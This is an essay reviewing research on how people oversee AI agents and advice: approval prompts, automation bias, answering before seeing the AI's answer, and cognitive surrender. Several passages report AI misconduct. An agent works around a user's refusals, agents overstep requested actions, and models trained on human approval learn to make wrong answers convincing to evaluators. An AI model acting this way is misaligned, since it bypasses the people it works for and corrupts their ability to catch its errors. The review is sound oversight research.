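Anthropic provides better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated filter that decides which actions to allow, blocked 89% of the same commands.

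Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and the testers had little reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. On the cost-benefit view, people should catch more when they could lose their own files. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the filter missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. It also acknowledges that switching to the filter could make things worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

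People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants who approved or rejected each action blocked roughly 60% of those seven. One likely reason they did better is that 39% of the actions they saw were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also practised judging examples beforehand.

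Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules that allowed certain types of action, prohibited them or made the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the first group, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. If fatigue from too many prompts were the main problem, this group should have done better. Perhaps they felt that their rules already protected them, so they thought errors were less likely and saw less need to be careful.

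*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) emphasizes fatigue more. It treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each prompt makes her less careful with later ones. By the three-hundredth routine approval, she may let through a malicious action that she would have caught if the system had asked her only five times. Under the rule, the cost of a check includes the attention it takes from the next one. This fits the decline among Anthropic's testers, though they may also have learned during the session that the commands were nearly always safe.

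Many users avoid deciding whether to check each action by approving actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had used it around 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

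This is a sensible approach if most mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface are irreversible. But checking matters most for those actions, and an interruption may come too late to stop them. Experienced users' higher interruption rate also isn't evidence that they catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

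People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without much checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The cost-benefit view can explain this, since developers have to deal with faulty code that stays in their project, while the effects of an action may never appear there. But developers who knew about security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The view predicts the opposite if knowing about such problems makes people think errors are more likely or more harmful. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, in which case the survey is little help in judging how awareness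 affects checking.

Some approval prompts tell users so little that they are hardly worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any code. Reading the prompt takes almost no time but reveals almost nothing about that code, so a useful check means opening the file, which takes much longer.

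Rejecting an action may not prevent the harm either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an agent that continued with another approach after a user refused several of its requests. If the agent can get around a refusal, the user has less to gain by checking. The study also cautions that users may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going, rather than growing trust.

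### Errors that a quick check misses

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The fly it used happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

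In another task, agents had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. This quick check reveals some serious errors, but not a shift of a single video frame. Such a shift can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that starts counting at zero and another that starts at one. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, even though every label is off by one frame.

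So the chance that a check reveals an error depends on the kind of error and on how carefully the reviewer looks. A thorough check can take more time than it is likely to save. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart. Reading all the messages would take about half an hour. If missing an error would lose the reviewer 100 minutes, as in the earlier example, and reading the messages gave a one-in-two chance of finding it, this would be worthwhile only if the reviewer thought the answer was more than 60% likely to be wrong.

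Passi and Singh conclude that organisations shouldn't hold users responsible for supervising systems that weren't designed to be supervised. They warn that such users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. The rule supports this conclusion, because a heavier penalty for missing an error does little to make checking worthwhile when the check has almost no chance of revealing it. Users need checks that work, and the time and authority to act on what they find.

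Mitchell and colleagues add that the person supervising an agent is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so every check delays her own work. They recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A separate reviewer would have less reason to hurry, but would probably need longer to understand what the agent was trying to do.

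Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents, arguing that oversight "degrades the overseer". If so, skipping a check, even when that makes sense at the time, could make later checks slower and less effective. Training agents on tired reviewers' approvals could make this worse, because the agents would learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and checks would reveal even less. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't test it.

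### Does the rule explain deference?

Strong automation bias is a difficult case for this view, because the person already has the evidence against the AI and needs no further effort to get it. One of the maze experiments suggests that people don't defer when the evidence is obvious enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the colour of the AI's route after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. However, the sample was tiny, and whether a line crosses a wall is a plain matter of fact.

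Evidence in real work is usually less clear. The nurses who followed misleading predictions may have saved effort by letting the AI interpret each patient's data. Saving effort doesn't explain why the pathologists gave up correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones, because they had already done the work. The rule covers whether a person gathers evidence, but not what she concludes from it.

Checking may have other costs that could explain why people don't do it, such as the discomfort of disagreeing with a machine or the risk of blame for overruling it. But if we assume a hidden cost every time a person fails to check, the rule would fit any behaviour, so it would predict nothing. Skitka's students underestimated their aid and could have checked it at a glance, yet they usually followed its wrong instructions. They may have had too little at stake to bother, but nobody measured what they thought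 was at stake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring value separately from reliance. They let 76 other people choose whether to solve mazes with an explanation for less pay or without one for more. People gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted route than for written directions. This matched the reliance results, in which the highlighted route was the explanation that reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong.

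However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted that highlighting the route would reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes, and it didn't. They suggest those mazes may not have been hard enough. That may be true, but the theory is difficult to refute if researchers can decide how hard a task was after seeing the results.

The rule predicts that a reviewer who has stopped checking will start again when a missed error would have worse consequences for her, even if she trusts the AI as much as before. That would be surprising if people simply deferred to the AI. The maze experiment on pay provides some support for the prediction. The same people worked under both bonuses, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents.

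## Whether judging before seeing the AI's answer protects the reviewer

An employer who can't make checking easy or pay well for it can still require it by having the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Some evidence suggests this would change her behaviour. In judge-advisor experiments, people commit to an estimate before the advice arrives and then discount the advice, whereas in most automation experiments they see the aid's output first or alongside the evidence and tend to follow it.

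According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), many studies of AI advice now use the judge-advisor sequence, in which people give their own answer before seeing the advice. Reviewers at work often read the AI's answer first, so if judging first reduces deference, these studies will underestimate how much reviewers defer.

### How the order could produce both results

The simplest way the order could matter is through anchoring. Suppose people start from the first number they have and move three-tenths of the way toward the next one. A reviewer would put some quantity at 40 on her own, and the AI puts it at 60. If she answers first, she moves from 40 to 46, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3. If she sees the AI's estimate first, she moves from 60 to 54, giving it a weight of 0.7. An advice researcher looking at the first case would say that she discounts advice, and a human factors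 researcher looking at the second would say that she defers to machines, but her habit is the same in both.

People also favour an answer because it is theirs. Trouche's participants stuck to whichever number they believed they had written, even when the researchers had secretly swapped their own number for someone else's. *Context of advice* points out that people can combine estimates accurately when none of the estimates is their own, and can allow for differences in advisers' ability. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may never form an opinion of her own to favour.

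Judging first also reduces the effort of checking the AI's answer. A radiologist who has already studied a scan needs almost no extra effort to compare her findings with the AI's. If she sees the AI's findings first, she has to decide whether to study the scan herself, and when the AI is reliable, that often won't seem worth her time.

Some earlier results don't fit this account. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's probability from the start and still gave their own knowledge too much weight. Many of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when Claude Code argued for the other side. Only experiments that change the order and nothing else can show how much it matters.

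### An early test with pictures of meals

Cognitive forcing uses interface rules to make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such rules with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained the replacements it suggested.

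In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first (and could then revise), wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it, depending on the design. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI advice | 64% | 8% |
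| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | no advice given | 49% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage from the wrong advice. However, accuracy over all the questions was about the same (57% with forcing and 56% without), which suggests that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the benefit may not be specific to answering first, and a 30-second wait might help as much.

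They also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is mostly a correlation in which people who liked or trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but were almost as willing to use them. Willingness averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8, a difference that chance could explain.

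This was early work on a very simple decision aid. The AI made one short suggestion, and anyone who looked carefully at the picture could see its mistakes. A rater checking a page of tax advice can't spot an error that easily.

### Tests with professionals

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the effect of when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's results. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's results and could revise.

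The AI marked a finding with a red triangle whenever its confidence reached 60%. The evidence for a finding should be nearly the same just below that line as just above it. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing the results reported 25% and 40%. This second group hardly ever revised an answer, so the triangle can't account for much of their increase. The triangle probably caused the extra increase in the first group.

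Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time, although it was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The radiologists discounted advice much more heavily than Yaniv's students did.

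Whether judging before seeing the AI's answer protected the radiologists depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the findings with the clearest right answers, radiologists who answered first were 4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and 2 points less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). At those rates, answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small for a study of 19 people, so that threshold is imprecise, but an AI would have to be far from reliable before answering first improved accuracy. An employer who cares mainly about catching the AI's errors might still want radiologists to answer first.

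Radiologists accepted the AI's flags for conditions that needed immediate care almost equally often whether they saw the flags from the start or answered first. For less urgent findings, they accepted 76% of flags when they saw them from the start and 65% when they answered first. Perhaps radiologists look for dangerous conditions themselves regardless of what the AI has marked, as the cost-benefit view would predict.

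In an earlier experiment, laypeople predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and the researchers found little difference between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the data and measured separately how much people lost by relying on the AI too much or too little overall and how much they lost by failing to tell when to rely on it. People who answered first lost less through their overall level of reliance but slightly more through failing to tell when to rely on the AI, so they were no better at picking out its mistakes.

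A first answer may also lose its influence with time. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave their unaided estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. That is more weight than people usually give advice just after committing to an answer. But the experts presumably looked at each image afresh, and a two-week-old estimate is an imperfect record of their second judgement, so the analysis may understate how much their own judgement influenced the final answer. The paper also cites a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer risk estimates an average weight of about 0.54, well above the usual 0.39.

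### The heart-sound trial

The most recent test gives less reason to rely on having reviewers answer first. In November 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The results here come from the commentator Neely's summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), not from the trial paper itself.

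The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Physicians who had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer did not perform better. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also the rates at which physicians caught its errors.

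It is hard to say why answering first would make people worse at this. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw. That may have misled some physicians before the AI's answer appeared, and if the AI then agreed with them, it would have confirmed the mistake. The difference could also be partly chance, since it comes from one block of a trial with 48 people and Neely gives no measure of uncertainty.

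The physicians' failure to notice the decline is more worrying. Physicians who answer first can see how often the AI disagrees with them, which should happen more as the AI gets worse. But without feedback, they can't tell whether the AI is wrong or they misheard.

The trial tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail as abruptly as the trial's AI did. Neely reports that the researchers call the result initial evidence. It is still a reason to test answering first on a particular task before adopting it as a safeguard. But the radiologists who answered first resisted the AI's errors slightly better, so the effect seems to depend on how good people's first answers are.

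### What independent answers preserve

Even if answering first doesn't improve the reviewer's final decision, it gives her employer a judgement that the AI hasn't influenced, which is useful for checking the AI's answers. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. A reviewer working alone would get 70% right, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. The two will agree on 620 answers, of which 560 are correct. An answer is therefore 80% likely to be right before she reviews it and about 90% likely if she agrees. She will also disagree with 140 of the AI's 200 errors, so her employer can look for errors among the answers they disagree on.

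Suppose she sees the AI's answers first, copies half of them and judges the rest as before. She agrees with 810 answers, of which 84% are correct, and objects to only 70 of the 200 errors. Her employer can't tell which agreements are copies, so each one is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. If she copies every answer, her approval adds no information.

The AI's answer also has to be independent of the reviewer's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the AI, physicians scored 75%.

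Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's own 48% of the time when it had received her answers and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Her answers sometimes influenced the AI even though it was instructed to disregard them. A physician might therefore take the AI's agreement as a second opinion when the AI is partly repeating her own. Developers can prevent this by generating the AI's answer before the model receives hers.

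### Combining answers without giving advice

If independent answers contain more information, an employer could combine them directly instead of asking the reviewer to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way of doing this. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

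Berger and colleagues applied this rule to 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In every dataset, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The table shows what happened when the AI and the first person disagreed.

| | Person reconsiders after seeing the AI's answer | Second person breaks the tie independently |
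|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice mostly kept their answer, whether the advice was good or bad. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured as signal detection sensitivity, was only about 0.4. When the AI was correct, a second person with no earlier answer to defend sided with it twice as often as the first person did.

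A simplified version of Berger and colleagues' model shows where the gain comes from. Let *h* be the chance that each person is right, *a* the chance that the AI is right, *t* the rate at which people adopt correct advice that contradicts them, and *f* the rate at which they adopt incorrect advice. If all errors are independent, the two methods' accuracies are

$$\text{tie-break} = ha + h^2(1-a) + h(1-h)a$$

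$$\text{advice} = ha + h(1-a)(1-f) + (1-h)a\,t$$

If the reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, then at the adoption rates in the table, the tie-break method is right 83% of the time and the advice method 75%. Always copying the AI would be right 80% of the time.

But the tie-break method is worse at catching the AI's errors. It corrects an error only if both people independently get the answer right, which happens 49% of the time in this example. A single person who sees the advice corrects 56% of the errors. The real data show the same pattern. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the advice method and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The method does well overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

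A developer who wants to stop one disastrous action would need a different rule. If two people like those in the example judged every action independently, and either could block it, they would catch 91% of the AI's errors but also block 51% of its correct outputs. Independent judgements let the developer choose between these rules, because she can see who objected to what before anyone deferred.

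The tie-break method also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage may come from extra human work rather than from independent judgement. Berger and colleagues suggest having junior staff make the first judgement and saving scarce experts for the disagreements.

### Self-confidence and the reviewer with no opinion

Whether reviewers keep their first answer after seeing the AI's depends partly on how confident they were in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. Where the two disagreed, the odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence. At that rate, if someone with the lowest confidence had a 60% chance of switching, someone with the highest would have about a 15% chance. The effect remained after the researchers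 allowed for whether each answer was correct, so confident people weren't keeping their answers only because they were right.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar pattern with advice from a language model. They asked 200 people to plan events such as a staff retreat, with the option of seeing a plan from GPT-4. People who were less confident in themselves, or more confident in the AI, asked for the plan more often and stayed closer to it.

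In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues removed three important steps from the AI's plan and showed it to some of 300 people, chosen at random. Those who saw it covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. But they included only 18% of the removed steps, while the others included 25%. Leaving out these steps is an error of omission, like those Skitka's students made. People who were more confident in themselves included more of the removed steps, so their confidence had some basis.

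People's confidence is a less useful guide once they have seen the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues report that the pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more. An employer who wants to know which approvals to trust should therefore ask reviewers how confident they are before showing them the AI's answer.

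Some reviewers know too little to form a useful judgment before seeing the AI's answer. A rater who knows nothing about a country's tax rules, for example, can only guess. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people working alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only 51% of the time, while the AI managed 87%. With people like these, a tie-break is close to a coin toss. Setting *h* to 0.5 and *a* to 0.8 in the formula above gives an accuracy of 65%, much worse than using the AI alone. Of the 16 comparisons Berger and colleagues made using AI advice with explanations, three went against the tie-break method, and all three came from this dataset.

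Forcing such a reviewer to guess could even do harm. Trouche's participants discounted advice just as heavily when they had answered in a hurry, so the reviewer might defend a guess against correct advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2012), Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people use others' opinions to estimate the calories in various foods. Those who had no chance to form their own opinion first were more accurate but less confident than the rest.

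However, those participants could compare other people's opinions with one another. A reviewer with a single AI answer and no opinion of her own has nothing to compare it with. It is usually sensible for her to accept the answer, but she will then catch none of its errors. Asking the same model several times would be a poor substitute for other people's opinions, since its answers are likely to share mistakes.

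A reviewer who can't work out the full answer before seeing the AI's may still be able to answer an easier question first. For example, an engineer can't write every command before her AI agent does, but she could list the files a task should affect before she reads the agent's request. A command that deletes any other file would then conflict with her list. None of these experiments tested this kind of first answer.

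## Whether reviewers can recognise a language model's errors

A reviewer without her own answer to compare with the AI's can still catch an error if something about the AI's answer makes her suspicious. With a human source, she might notice hesitation, vagueness or an obvious interest in persuading her. A language model's errors may come with none of these signs.

### The Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis

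In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) contrasts Mercier's argument that mass persuasion usually fails with a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. That study, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that AI-written messages changed people's attitudes more than human-written ones did. Maynard suggests that language models get past epistemic vigilance, even when nobody designed them to deceive, because they lack the features that normally make people doubt a source.

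On this hypothesis, a chatbot's fluency, helpfulness and lack of apparent self-interest are real, but they don't mean what they would mean in a person. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals". Someone who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, but a language model writes equally polished sentences whether they are true or false. Patient attention to your question suggests goodwill in a person because it takes time and effort, but it takes a chatbot almost none.

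People already ignore many signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim to sell the best coffee in town. Maynard replies that people ignore the signals because they can see how easy they are to produce, and because the advertiser obviously wants their money. A chatbot's answer, however, looks as if it took expertise to write.

Suppose that people who know a subject talk about it fluently 80% of the time, and people who don't know it do so 20% of the time. If a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to know the subject or not, hearing him talk fluently should make her 80% confident that he knows it. But if a language model is fluent 99% of the time whether it is right or wrong, its fluency is no evidence that it is right. A reviewer who treats the model's fluency like a person's will be 80% confident in its answers even if only half of them are right.

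Maynard describes two further ways AI could weaken people's defences. People may rely on the AI to evaluate an answer for them, and training tends to produce models that flatter and agree with their users. He distinguishes all this from automation bias because he thinks a chatbot prompts the kind of trust people give to other people.

Some results would count against this hypothesis. If people spot a chatbot's false claims as easily as equally well-written false claims from a person, missing cues can't explain why they accept the chatbot's errors. Maynard also speculates that cognitively sophisticated people may be more vulnerable than others, and evidence that they are less vulnerable would refute this. He allows that people might learn to read chatbots, as they learned to distrust advertising, and the problem would then shrink with experience.

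### Judging what the AI says

A reviewer can compare a message with what she knows, even if the usual cues about its source are missing. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 Polish students each read one of three dialogues in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same style and at the same length. One was accurate, another contained unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the third contained invented science, such as that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways.

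On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the accurate dialogue's credibility at 5.3 on average, and the other two at 3.7 and 3.4. Since all three were equally fluent, this counts against a strong version of Maynard's hypothesis, in which fluency stops people from being vigilant.

Students also answered questions about how likely their own views on health were to be wrong. Those who scored higher on this measure of intellectual humility found the false dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but rated the accurate one about the same as other students did (−0.04). Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility makes people doubt bad content without making them sceptical of everything. That may be right, but only 33 students read each dialogue, and the differences between these correlations could be due to chance. Humility didn't predict whether students realised that an AI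 was involved. The researchers take this as a sign that people judge content separately from its source.

However, the students were not especially good at this. They rated invented biology near the middle of the scale and found it about as credible as the milder claims. A wrong date in a summary of a tax rule would give a reviewer far fewer signs of an error.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested errors that are harder to notice. In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and got about half right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct.

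In the first two experiments, the chatbot's success depended on how much participants thought they knew. In their first conversation, which was about a question they felt confident on, a chatbot that disagreed with them changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they felt least sure about, it was equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood.

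The third experiment suggests that people were responding to the arguments. Participants who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer were no more likely to accept a true hint than a false one. When participants had a conversation with the chatbot and received no feedback, it persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. So people can tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, as the vigilance theory predicts, provided they know something about the subject.

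Jones and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to testing Maynard's hypothesis, because some of the advisers were other participants instead of a chatbot. On the final question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The chatbot's rates were 78% and 63%. The gap was smaller for the chatbot (15 percentage points, compared with 32 for humans), as Maynard would expect, but the difference between the gaps could be due to chance.

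Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had earlier rejected, at 26%, compared with 43% for false answers they had originally chosen. Perhaps their lack of conviction showed when arguing for answers they had rejected, and a chatbot's text gives no such sign. But the chatbot's messages were also about four times as long, so it may have offered more arguments.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

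A reviewer who can't recognise individual errors might still learn that an AI makes a lot of them. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave participants four conversations with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong. In the fifth conversation, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of. The table shows how many people it persuaded to abandon the correct answer.

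| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who didn't see the correct answers learned nothing useful from four wrong arguments in a row, as the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Earlier research had found that people can pick out poor human advisers without feedback, for example when an estimate is absurd. A choice between two answers provides fewer clues, and a chatbot can make either answer sound reasonable.

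Feedback helped people resist a bad chatbot, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to a good one's errors. People who knew that the chatbot had been right four times were much more likely to accept its first error. Someone who reviews a reliable AI and often learns the correct answers is in the same position.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't judge an answer can say so and pass it to someone who can. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

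Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Only some participants could consult the model. The figures below come from different experiments in the series and are for people who earned nothing extra for accuracy.

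| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people declined to answer | 44% | 3% |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 |

People declined between 17% and 44% of questions when they worked without AI, but the unpaid groups never declined more than 6% when they had it.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. It therefore made sense to answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers repeated the rule with every question, paid participants without AI declined 41% of the time, compared with 32% for unpaid participants. With AI, the figures were 8% and 2%. Paid participants also consulted the AI less often, and got 16% of questions right with its help, compared with 11% for unpaid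 participants.

At those rates, a person with access to the AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without it. The results were similar in the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked the questions to make the AI fail. Someone who has never seen a film, and has found chatbots usually right about such things, has good reason to give the chatbot's answer. So the fall in "I don't know" answers doesn't by itself show poor judgement. The loss of two-thirds of the correct answers is harder to excuse, although some of those would have been lucky guesses about colours.

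Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. Some newer models answered several of the same questions correctly. But when a model invents a detail about an obscure film, nothing in the answer shows that the detail is false, and reviewers will meet similar errors wherever a model lacks knowledge.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people could solve themselves, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

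In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave gave most participants a chatbot they could choose to consult while solving puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

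Part of the 80% is due to the puzzles themselves, because many people would have given the tempting answer without the chatbot. Overall accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These averages include puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot, so its effect on those who consulted it was probably larger.

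Shaw and Nave also found that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%. Among people with access, those who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for other participants. But they also did better without the chatbot, solving 64% of the puzzles compared with 42% for the others. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% right, so its errors still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

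In the first experiment, participants who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. If one person had an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the test would have a chance of about 48%, and someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 93%. People who enjoy thinking hard also did better when the chatbot was wrong, and Jones and colleagues found that such people were the best at resisting persuasion in their experiments. This is evidence against Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users, though he may mean subtler influence than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

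People could also resist by hardly using the chatbot. In the second experiment, about a third of participants consulted it at most once, and their accuracy was about the same whether it was set to give right or wrong answers. A reviewer can't protect herself this way, because her job is to read what the AI produces.

### Training that makes errors convincing

In these experiments, the researchers chose which errors people would see. Outside the laboratory, a model's training affects what its errors look like, and training on human approval could make those errors harder to catch.

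Suppose raters approve 60% of wrong answers that come with a convincing argument and 20% of those that come with a poor one. Training a model on their approval would then reward a wrong answer three times as often if it is argued well. If half of the model's wrong answers are convincingly argued before training, raters catch 60% of its errors. If all of them are after training, raters catch only 40%, even though they check just as carefully.

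In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's approval. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They reported that the training made the models more convincing to people with limited time, but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

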